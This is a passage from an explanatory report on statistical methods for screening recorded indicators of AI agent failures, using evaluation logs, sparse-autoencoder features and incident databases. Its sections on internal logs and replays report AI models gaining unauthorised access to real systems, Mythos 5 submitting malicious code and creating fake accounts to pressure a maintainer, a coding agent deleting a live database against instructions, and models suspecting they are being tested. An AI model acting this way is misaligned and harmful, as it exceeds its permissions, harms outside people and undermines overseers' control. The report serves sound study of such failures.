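Their predictors used the words in the run so far, but not the issue's description or the model's name. They compared these predictors with two scores that don't use the run: the issue's difficulty, measured by how many of 16 other models failed it, and the model's failure rate on other issues. The table covers the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20. Its last two columns split the same-issue pairs by whether the failed run came from the model that was weaker overall or the one that was stronger.

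| Score | Overall AUC | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's failure rate | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Words in the run | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

A predictor that detects bad runs should score above 0.50 in both of the last two columns. The word-based predictor scores below 0.50 when the stronger model failed, so it seems to distinguish the models by their style and assign higher failure scores to the weaker one. Adding its score to issue difficulty and model identity changed the overall AUC by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). It made no measurable difference within issues either.

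Bad runs may still be common. Shi and Assunção also analysed repeated attempts by two older models at 522 issues. The issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between attempts by the same model at the same issue accounted for 42%. Chance events during a run clearly matter, but the words in the log gave these predictors little information about them.

Task difficulty can cause both an indicator and a failure, as in the earlier example of repeated commands. Including difficulty in the statistical model would help if the team measures it without using the outcomes of the runs being screened.

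### Repeated attempts are not independent failures

Suppose the 400 runs in the invented evaluation are five attempts at each of 80 tasks, and all 12 failures come from three hard tasks. Take a null indicator that is a fixed property of the task, such as its programming language, and is present in 40 of the 80 tasks. The chance that all three hard tasks have it is

$$\frac{40\times39\times38}{80\times79\times78}\approx 0.12$$

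If the 12 failures were independent, the chance that all of them had the indicator would be about 0.0002. But for indicators of this kind, the 12 failures amount to only three independent ones, so about 36 of 300 null indicators would be present in every failure.

Random half-samples would not reveal the problem, because most splits put failures from all three tasks in both halves. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid it by keeping all attempts at a task in the same cross-validation fold and by resampling whole groups of attempts when they calculate uncertainty. In stability selection, subsampling by task would also avoid it.

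### Do dependency features add anything to run length?

This choice can reverse a result. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) asked whether it helps to know which earlier steps each step relied on. For example, if an agent edits a file it last changed in step 7, the edit depends on step 7. Zhao summarised these links with four features: the number of links per step, the length of the longest chain, the largest share of the run's steps that rely directly on one step, and the largest share that a single step relies on.

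The comparison was a logistic model of run size, meaning counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Adding the four dependency features changed its cross-validated AUC as follows:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Failures | AUC of run size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (customer service) | 660 | 165 | 363 | 0.619 | +0.046 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 600 | 35 | 540 | 0.628 | +0.085 |
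| SWE-Gym (coding) | 376 | 376 | 188 | 0.663 | +0.142 |
| OpenHands (coding) | 600 | 574 | 312 | 0.698 | −0.004 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 278 | 278 | 139 | 0.722 | −0.015 |
| Web navigation | 600 | 203 | 399 | 0.765 | −0.009 |

Run size alone predicts failure moderately well in every collection. The dependency features seem to improve on it in three, but those gains are fragile. The SWE-agent runs cover only 35 tasks, and their gain went from +0.085 to −0.011 when Zhao kept all attempts at a task together in cross-validation. The tau-bench gain fell to +0.028, and its 95% interval included zero once the analysis allowed for the sampling of tasks.

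SWE-Gym has one run per task, so repeated attempts cannot explain its gain of 0.142. The baseline was too simple because it assumed that the log-odds of failure change linearly with run size. When Zhao added the logarithm and the reciprocal of the number of steps to the baseline, the gain from the dependency features fell to −0.006. The features had apparently been capturing a curved relationship between run length and failure.

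Zhao also computed the features after randomly rewiring the links between steps. Each step still relied on the same number of earlier steps, but those steps were chosen at random. The real features beat the rewired ones by at most 0.011 in any collection and did worse in three. Two of the four features depend only on the number of links, so rewiring could not change them, which limits what this comparison could detect.

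None of the six differences was significant after Holm's correction, which controls the family-wise error rate like Bonferroni but is slightly less strict. But no difference could have been significant, however good the real features were. Holm's method compares the smallest of six p-values with 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and with 25 counterfeits per collection, the smallest possible p-value was 1/26, or about 0.038, so the small size of the differences is better evidence than their lack of significance.

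### Reading failure from internal activations

Internal activations offer many more candidate predictors. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audited GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the correct answer was the recipient's name. It failed 61 of 300 trials.

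Their candidates came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognise. This dictionary had 24,576 features, which gave about 0.0025 failures per candidate, even fewer than the 0.04 in the invented evaluation.

After Holm's correction, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was active in 42 failures but only three successes. The word "keys" explained this result. Each sentence mentioned one of eight objects, and the model failed 42 of the 45 trials with "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255.

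The top feature predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839. A yes/no column for whether the sentence contains "the keys" would do just as well:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{42}{61}+\frac{236}{239}\right)=0.838$$

The 45 trials with this object resemble repeated attempts at one hard task. Any feature that responds only to this object will look like a strong predictor, whatever caused the failures. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi left these trials out, only 19 failures remained, and the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5.

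They ranked the features on all 300 trials and then cross-validated the top ones on the same trials, so the test data influenced which features were chosen. This biases upward both the AUC of 0.839 and the 0.927 reported for the top 100 features. For the single top feature the bias is probably small, because the effect of the word is so large. The raw activations, 768 numbers per trial with no ranking, reached 0.929. All 24,576 autoencoder features together reached 0.933, so the autoencoder gave the signal a readable label but hardly improved the prediction.

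They also tested whether the top feature caused the failures. When they removed its contribution from the activations, the model got two of the 45 trials right, compared with three before. This feature alone does not account for the failures, but the cause could still involve several features or an earlier part of the network.

They repeated the audit with different random seeds for generating the sentences, making five sets in all. In each set, 75% to 93% of the trials with "the keys" failed, but the original top feature ranked first in only one. This is what one would expect from near-duplicate features that carry the same signal.

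The dictionary of features can also change with the autoencoder's random seed. The five audits all used the same autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the seed. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features recurred either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were more often tied to surface details of the text. Automatic descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

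A team that retrains its autoencoder could therefore lose an indicator on its shortlist. The information may still be present in another form, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features as a group cover much the same part of the activation space each time the autoencoder is trained. They used a different layer of GPT-2 and a smaller dictionary, so the 75% figure may not apply to the audited autoencoder.

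### How many failures, and what control of errors?

Only the GPT-2 audit controlled false positives among individual indicators. Three of the other studies corrected for multiple tests, but those tests compared whole predictors or sets of features.

| Study | Runs | Failures | Control of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 23,451 in nine data sets | 123 in SWE-smith, about 7,220 in WebArena | None for the selected indicators |
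| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 153,944 in the three main collections | About 106,000 | Holm's correction for tests of predictors within tasks |
| Shi and Assunção | 3,492 | 994 | Holm's correction for comparisons of predictors |
| Zhao | 3,114 in six collections | 1,941 | Holm's correction across collections |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | 61 | Holm's correction across 24,576 features |

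No published study appears to have applied stability selection with its error bound to records of AI failures. The available studies also provide little evidence about rare failures, because they mostly concern agents that could not complete ordinary tasks. About 20% of the trials failed in the GPT-2 audit and 90% of the runs in Zhao's SWE-agent collection, compared with 3% in the invented evaluation. A dozen serious failures in 400 runs would allow far fewer comparisons between failed and successful attempts at the same task. At most twelve tasks could be used, and any without a successful attempt would have to be excluded.

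## What can AI incident reports contribute?

Public incident databases hold thousands of failures that caused real trouble, and most evaluation records contain no such failures. But the databases list only failures, and every method described so far compares failures with runs that went well. Without those runs, researchers can't tell whether a feature that most incidents share is just as common in successful runs.

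Suppose a database holds 100 reports of a coding agent deleting a user's files, and in 80 of them the agent had permission to run commands without asking. These reports can't show whether the permission predicts deletion, because the database does not contain the share of all the agent's runs that have it. If that share is below 80%, runs with the permission delete files more often than the others do. If it is 80%, the permission has no association with deletion, and if it is 95%, runs with the permission delete files less often.

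Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how often people report the harm. If use doubles and the share of incidents reported rises from 10% to 15%, the count triples even if each use is no more likely to cause harm.

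Comparing incidents with one another doesn't reliably show which factors cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents. Among the 336 in which a generative system itself acted, 8% of the records about assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues don't attribute this difference to autonomy, because many records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was harmed, and the mix of demonstrations and real events differs greatly between levels of autonomy.

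### Adding a comparison group

Epidemiologists handle this problem with case-control studies. They collect people who have a disease (the cases), sample people without it from the same population (the controls), and compare how often each group had some exposure. For AI incidents, the controls would be ordinary runs of the same system from the same period.

Suppose the team in the example samples 400 ordinary runs and finds the permission in 200 of them:

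| | File deletions | Ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| With permission | 80 | 200 |
| Without permission | 20 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (80/20)/(200/200) = 4. Because deletions are rare, this is roughly the ratio of the failure rates, so runs with the permission delete files about four times as often as runs without it.

The team doesn't need to know how many ordinary runs there were. A random sample shrinks both numbers in the right-hand column by the same factor, which cancels out. Incomplete reporting also cancels out, provided that failures with and without the permission are equally likely to reach the database. The team can't estimate the failure rate from this sample, because the 100 failures among 500 runs reflect only its choice of sample size. If a logistic model is correct, the sampling changes only the intercept β₀. A team can therefore screen many indicators this way.

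Biased sampling changes the result in a predictable way. Let r₁ and r₀ be the probabilities that a failure with and without the indicator enters the database, and let s₁ and s₀ be the corresponding probabilities that an ordinary run enters the sample. Then, on average over large samples,

$$\text{observed odds ratio}\approx\text{true odds ratio}\times\frac{r_1}{r_0}\times\frac{s_0}{s_1}$$

If journalists are twice as likely to cover a deletion when the agent acted without asking, the observed ratio of 4 corresponds to a true ratio of 2.

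Controls from the wrong period can distort the estimate more. Suppose the developer made the permission a default in June, which raised its share of ordinary runs from 20% to 80%, and all 100 deletions happened after that, 80 of them in runs with the permission. Controls from the summer give an odds ratio of 1, but controls from the spring give (80/20)/(20/80) = 16, so a null predictor looks very strong. If the team instead samples runs that users complained about, a real association can look weaker, because those runs may share many features with the failures. Choosing controls that match the failures on the permission itself would hide its effect completely.

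The team must also measure each indicator the same way for both groups. A reporter may ask a victim whether the agent ignored an instruction to stop, while nobody asks users whose runs went well.

A modest number of controls gives most of the achievable precision. By the rough measure used earlier, 12 failures with 48 ordinary runs give 80% of the precision that they would with unlimited ordinary runs. A strict screen still benefits from more controls. If an indicator is present in six of 12 failures and four of 48 ordinary runs, the one-sided p-value is 0.0026. With 388 ordinary runs and about the same share showing the indicator, it is 0.0004.

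### What the databases hold

These are the main public sources in late 2026:

| Source | Size | Origin of the records | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July | Editors group public reports by incident | Harms, with optional labels for technical causes and autonomy |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November | Software groups news articles by event | Type of harm, people affected, industry, country |
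| AIAAIC Repository | More than 1,000 incidents beyond those in the AIID | Editors select incidents and controversies | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Draws on the AIID | Relabels AIID incidents | Cause, type of risk, severity of harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records in September | A curator merges reports from 17 kinds of source | Autonomy, tools, trigger, safeguards, whether harm occurred |

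The figure for AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is inferred from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged three of the databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents between 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and the OECD monitor added 6,129.

That is far below the OECD's total, partly because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also lists hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm. Its entries for 10 November 2026 include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years. The monitor also uses AI to write its summaries and to explain why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. A team studying failures would need to check these labels, as Allmendinger and colleagues did.

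The timing of entries partly reflects how editors work. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) explains that some came from a review of older reporting. One cluster concerned Kosovo, but this does not show that AI had become more dangerous there.

The unit of counting also varies from one database entry to another. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A few of the 2025 entries covered whole groups of users, and three described safety tests rather than harm to a real user.

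Incident data can contain several records of the same event. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records into others for this reason. If duplicates remain, stability selection could put copies of one event in both halves of a data split, and the halves would no longer be independent. A dominant source can also distort the record. One website supplied 75 of the 336 main records in the registry, and removing them raises the share that involve real harm from 24% to 31%.

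For screening, the most serious gap in incident reports is technical detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. Press reports seldom include how often an agent repeated a command or hit an editing error. The Agent Incident Registry requires more detail than the other databases and marks details as unknown when its sources do not establish them. Analysts should treat these unknowns as missing values, because coding them as "no" would make a predictor partly reflect how well each incident was reported.

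Incident reports can help a team decide what to test and record. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, a kind of failure InjecAgent doesn't test. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A team could recreate that situation in an evaluation and record the agent's permissions, instructions and commands in both successful and failed runs.

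### Press attention and severity

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press-based incident records. California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID, applying methods that health agencies use to track diseases from incomplete data.

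Between 2019 and early 2025, the AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, and no more than 0.20 when allowing for delays of up to six months. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but the AIID count rose slightly because of the press coverage.

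The mileage can also be used to calculate an incident rate. The AIID listed 39 incidents over a period in which the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or about 1.7 per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the fall could be due to chance. The rate is approximate because some incidents happened outside California.

Abraham and colleagues also looked at the severity of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID, using the database's ratings of impact on national security. Of these incidents, 33 were rated negligible and 39 minor, together 96%. Three were rated substantial and none severe. Because the ratings measure impact on national security, a low rating doesn't rule out serious harm to people. Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, are not among the three rated substantial.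 Those three concern a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

A team that used this field to select serious failures would have only three, and would exclude the fatal crashes. Reading the reports and applying its own definition of failure would be slower but much safer.

### Internal logs and reporting duties

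Developers' logs can supply both failures and ordinary runs. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it missed a set of runs with internet access.

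All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner, with prompts that wrongly told the model it had no internet access. To test whether either feature predicts such incidents, an analyst could compare them with other cybersecurity runs that had internet access. Those runs would be better controls than the full set of 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In the full set, internet access would look like an excellent predictor, but only because a model cannot break into an outside system without it. The four incidents comprise seven runs, but four of those runs attacked the same target, so they are not seven independent failures.

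Logs alone do not identify every failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A developer would need to link complaints to logs and keep the logs long enough to do so. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and organisations that deploy agents retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools for investigators.

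Legal duties could make such records more complete, but they are still narrow:

- **European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Near misses do not count. The Act set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so a team should check the current date before counting on these reports. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, which began in August 2025.
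- **California.** A law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It covers some events without actual harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.
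- **New York.** A similar law applies from 2027 and uses California's definition of an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. Australia's prime minister has since announced a regulator that would require rapid reporting, according to a November entry in the OECD monitor. The EU and California do not require authorities to publish the reports. Reports of serious incidents also leave out ordinary runs. California's rules for self-driving cars are more useful for screening because they also require mileage to be reported, but a case-control study would still need the features of ordinary trips.

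### Replaying an incident

A developer or evaluator with the full log can also replay an incident by restarting the model from a point shortly before the failure, changing one factor, and repeating this many times. This produces many trials from a single incident. Because the experimenter changes the factor deliberately, the comparison can show whether the factor affects the chance of failure, as well as whether the two are associated.

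Rerunning a model from an incident's transcript can correct a false impression, even if nothing is changed. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a larger replay after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

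In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the model submitted the code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as is common in long tasks, and added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications with 25 trials each, or 225 trials per model. A simulator produced all the tool results, so no trial could affect the real internet.

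Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials when the summary contained 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, it usually said that attacking was harmful and out of scope once the summary contained about four clarifications. When they kept all 16 and added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials. If the instruction had no effect, a difference this large in the same direction would occur by chance about three times in 100 billion.

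The results are very precise, but they come from one situation and do not show how the instruction would work elsewhere. Every trial also started after the model had planned the attack, so the results do not show how often a fresh run would reach that point. Because the first experiment added a varying number of randomly chosen clarifications, it measures the effect of adding more evidence, not the effect of any particular clarification.

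To test a wider range of situations, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran each one several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. These rates are harder to compare because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and newer Anthropic models, which attacked less, more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. Models may therefore fail at a different rate in a simulated replay than in real use.

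## How would a screen of recorded failure indicators be run?

The invented evaluation of 400 runs can illustrate such a screen. In this version, one AI agent attempts each of 80 coding tasks five times. Twelve runs fail across nine tasks. The agent fails one task three times, another twice, and seven others once each.

### Define the failure and fix the list

The team first writes down what counts as a failure, for example that the agent deleted or overwrote a file it had no permission to change. Two people then label every run by this rule without seeing the indicators. With so few failures, a single label can change the p-value substantially. If an indicator is present in 40 runs and in 7 of the 12 failures, the one-sided exact p-value is 0.00003. Relabelling one of those seven failures as a success raises it to 0.0002.

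The candidate list, q, the threshold τ, the random seed and the data split also go into the plan before anyone compares indicators with outcomes, because the bound would no longer hold if any of them were chosen by its results.

The team counts only indicators that appear before the failure, so it drops one such as "the agent restored files from a backup", which records the aftermath. Successful runs have no moment of failure at which to stop counting. If the team counts events up to the failure in failed runs but over the whole run in successful ones, each indicator has more time to appear in the successful runs. Using the same fixed window for every run avoids this. For example, if every run lasts at least 20 steps and no failure happens before step 21, the team can record all indicators over the first 20 steps.

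In the example, 40 of the 300 candidates fail the timing rule. Another 50 appear in fewer than four tasks, which is too few to learn from. The team merges the remaining 210 into 120 groups according to what they record. "Tool call timed out", "tool returned a timeout code" and "log contains the words *timed out*" become one indicator, which is present if any of the three is. (The algorithm of Faletto and Bien instead keeps the members separate while fitting the lasso, and afterwards represents each group by a weighted average of its members. A single yes/no column is easier to interpret here.)

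With q = 8 picks per half-sample and τ = 0.8, the original bound on the expected number of false positives is

$$E(V)\le\frac{8^2}{(2\times0.8-1)\times120}=\frac{64}{72}=0.89$$

This again assumes that the nulls are exchangeable and that the lasso does no worse than guessing. With p = 300 the formula would have given 0.36, but those 300 columns include duplicates and columns that the lasso could hardly ever pick.

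### Draw half-samples by task

The bound requires the two halves of a split to be independent, but attempts at the same task are not independent of each other. If the team randomly assigned individual runs to the halves, the task with three failures would have failures in both halves in about three out of four splits. Any quirk of that task could then make the lasso select the same null indicator in both halves.

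The team therefore splits the tasks into halves of 40 and keeps all five attempts at a task in the same half. It puts four of the nine failing tasks in one half and five in the other, so each half contains between four and eight failures. Fifty such splits give 100 half-samples. If several tasks come from the same software project, it would be safer to keep the whole project in one half.

Splitting by task also protects against relying on an indicator whose failures all come from one task. Only one half of each pair contains those failures, so the indicator will rarely be selected in much more than 50% of the half-samples.

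### Compare like with like

Splitting by task does not control for task difficulty, which can make an indicator common in failed runs even if it has no link to what went wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, for every coding agent studied, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer in 263 of 416 tasks. Agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks, which could explain much of the first pattern.

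One remedy is to add each task's failure rate to the lasso as an unpenalized column, so that an indicator must explain failures beyond what difficulty predicts. The rate should come from other models or an earlier evaluation. Computing it from the same 400 runs would leak the outcome, because a rate of zero means that every run of the task succeeded. Leaving each run out of its own task's rate would also leak the outcome. If one of a task's five runs failed, the rate would be 0% for the failed run and 25% for each successful run, so the failed run would appear to come from an easier task.

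The other remedy is to compare failed and successful runs of the same task. Conditional logistic regression does this for many indicators at once by modelling which of a task's five attempts failed, given how many did. *penalizedclr* (Djordjilović, Ponzi and colleagues, 2024) provides software that combines this model with the lasso and stability selection. The software draws half-samples of whole matched sets, which here would be tasks. The paper's simulations used matched pairs of one case and one control, with 100 candidate predictors, 20 of them real and very strong. At a threshold of 0.55, the method found 8% of the real predictors with 50 pairs, 44% with 100, 81% with 200 and 97% with 500.

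This joint search would find almost nothing with nine useful tasks, so the team uses the difficulty column in the main screen and saves the comparison within tasks for the few indicators that pass.

Suppose one of these is "a tool call timed out", which is present in 40 runs, 7 of them failures. These are its counts in the nine tasks with failures:

| Task | Failures in five attempts | Attempts with a timeout | Failures with a timeout |
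|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C and D, each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E and F, each | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| G and H, each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the failures fell at random among the attempts at each task, an average of 4.2 would coincide with a timeout, and the probability of seven or more doing so would be 0.048. This is far weaker evidence than the pooled table's probability of 0.00003. Part of the difference comes from having only 45 runs to compare. The rest comes from task difficulty, since timeouts occur in 29% of the runs of these nine tasks and in 8% of the other runs.

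A formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use gives a sense of how little nine tasks can reveal. If a score is unrelated to failure, the standard deviation of its AUC within tasks is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u F_uS_u(F_u+S_u+1)/12}}{\sum_u F_uS_u}$$

where F_u and S_u are the numbers of failures and successes in task u. Here σ is √20/40, or 0.11. By their rule that an effect must be about 2.8σ to be detected 80% of the time, only an AUC above roughly 0.81 would show up reliably.

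Holding the task fixed does not make an association causal. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared runs by 22 models on 108 tasks, with three attempts each. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Within these, successful runs kept closer to the set of tools that most successful runs use. Lee interprets the difference as causal on the assumption that the randomness in a model's sampling is unrelated to which attempts would succeed. But that randomness might, for example, produce an early mistake that both sends a run to unusual tools and causes it to fail. The difference in tool use was not detectable in the first half of the runs, so it could also be a result of runs having already gone wrong.

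### Test the screen on data with a known answer

Before looking at the real list, the team runs the whole procedure on altered data where it knows what the answer should be. Each alteration can expose different faults:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of the indicators, shuffled among tasks | Coding errors, or a tendency to pick rare columns | Nulls that overlap with real predictors, since shuffling removes the overlap |
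| Move each task's five outcomes to another task at random | More false positives than the bound allows when nothing is real | Indicators recorded after the failure, which this shuffle also makes null |
| Shuffle outcomes among attempts at the same task | Indicators that pass only because they mark hard tasks | Other causes shared by an indicator and the failure |
| Plant an artificial indicator in most of the failures | Faults that hide real predictors, and how strong a predictor must be to pass | False positives |

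The shuffled copies go into a separate run, so the main screen keeps its 120 candidates. If the shuffled copies often pass, something is wrong with the method or the code.

For the second check, the team might repeat the screen on 200 shuffles, moving outcomes in blocks. Scattering the 12 failures over individual runs would remove their clustering and make the problem look easier than it is. If the screen selects an average of two indicators per shuffle when the bound allows 0.89, the assumptions have failed and the team should not quote the bound.

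Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used similar controls when they looked for signs of failure in the hidden states of language models. A planted feature that encoded the outcome gave an AUC of 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels gave AUCs near 0.5. A software fault was therefore unlikely to explain the weak results on real data.

### Read the selection frequencies

Suppose the checks are clean and the screen returns these frequencies:

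| Indicator | Runs with it | Failures among them | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool call timed out | 40 | 7 | 86% |
| The project has more than 1,000 files | 60 | 8 | 81% |
| Same command three times in a row | 34 | 6 | 68% |
| The agent switched off a test | 14 | 3 | 39% |
| The agent opened a settings file | 90 | 5 | 22% |

The other 115 indicators have frequencies of about 4% on average. Two indicators reach the 80% threshold, and the team reports both, along with q, τ, the bound and the number of candidates. The bound of 0.89 applies to the average number of false indicators over repeated studies, so it can't show how many of these two are false. The chance that at least one null indicator passes could be as high as 89%, so the report should describe both as leads to investigate.

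Each task has its own project. Project size is therefore the same for all five attempts at a task, so it cannot be used to compare them. The eight failures on large projects came from five of the 12 tasks with large projects, while four of the other 68 tasks had a failure. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the one-sided p-value from 0.00005 to 0.003. Project size may help the team decide which tasks need supervision, but it cannot predict which attempt at a task will fail.

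The repeated command missed the threshold, so the team should not add it to the list. The team can still publish the command's frequency, and may look into the command if that takes little effort. A threshold of 68% would have given a bound of 1.5, but only if the team had chosen that threshold in advance.

An empty list would mean that no indicator was strong enough for this screen to pick out, but some of the 120 could still predict failure. If the screen misses most of the planted indicators that make failure nine times as likely, it could also have missed real predictors of that strength. The team should then publish the indicator definitions and counts so that it can combine them with data from later failures.

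### Why the selected effects are too large

Runs with a timeout failed 12.6 times as often as the others (17.5% versus 1.4%). That ratio is probably too high because the team looked at it only after timeouts had passed the screen.

The exact test from the earlier section on small counts required an indicator present in 40 runs to accompany at least 7 of the 12 failures. An indicator that makes failure nine times as likely accompanies 6 on average, one too few to pass. Any indicator that does pass appears to make failure at least 12.6 times as likely. If it actually makes failure three times as likely, the test result overstates its effect more than fourfold.

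Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that, for normally distributed estimates, this exaggeration grows as power falls and as the threshold becomes stricter. Their formula implies that, at the usual 5% level, significant estimates average about 1.4 times the true effect when power is 50% and about 3.7 times when it is 10%. They also proved that, when power is 50% or less, the usual confidence interval contains the true value less often than it should among significant results. A screen with a threshold strict enough to guard well against false positives therefore exaggerates the effects it finds.

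Their remedy is to shrink the estimate. If b is an estimate with standard error s, and true effects vary around zero with standard deviation t, the shrunken estimate is

$$b^*=\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,b$$

For timeouts, the odds ratio is 15, so b = log 15 = 2.71, with standard error s = 0.61. Setting the prior standard deviation t to 1 assumes that most true odds ratios lie between 1/7 and 7, and reduces the estimated odds ratio to about 7. Setting t to 0.5 reduces it to 3. The smaller t seems more suitable because most of the 120 candidates are probably null, but 12 failures are too few to determine which value is right.

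### Can a better interval replace new data?

Several methods try to correct estimates for selection. Schemet and Friedrich-Welz compared three of them in simulations in *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (June 2026). Sample splitting selects predictors on one half of the data and estimates their effects on the other. The debiased lasso adds a correction for the lasso's shrinkage. Exact post-selection inference calculates how estimates would be distributed across data sets in which the lasso selected the same predictors.

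The simulations included 75 to 800 patients and 10, 20 or 50 candidate predictors, and up to 30% of patients had no recorded event. Each scenario ran 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Power | False rejections of null effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Often close to 90%, less stable in small samples | Moderate | Sometimes too many |
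| Debiased lasso | Often close to 90% | Comparatively high | Mostly at the intended rate |
| Exact, penalty fixed in advance | Closest to its theory, with some variation | Low to moderate | Fewer than intended |
| Exact, penalty chosen from the data | Often below 90% | Low | Fewer than intended |

Sample splitting and the debiased lasso came close to 90% coverage mainly with 300 or more patients. The exact method gave the widest intervals, and its fixed penalty came from a simulated population of 100,000, which no real team would have. The debiased lasso estimates a predictor's effect given all the candidates, while the other two methods estimate its effect given only the selected ones.

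The debiased lasso looks best in the table, but it may suit yes/no indicators poorly. When Schemet and Friedrich-Welz applied the methods to real breast cancer records, the debiased lasso's intervals became much wider for yes/no and ordered variables. Even their smallest simulated data set had about 52 events, more than four times the number of failures in the invented evaluation.

In *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2022) found similar problems for continuous outcomes. In their realistic setting with 17 candidates, 26% of simulated data sets gave unstable exact intervals, some of them infinitely wide. Coverage was too low for predictors that the lasso selected less than half the time. Sample splitting was acceptable but inefficient. They reached similar conclusions for logistic regression in simulations with at least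 five events per variable.

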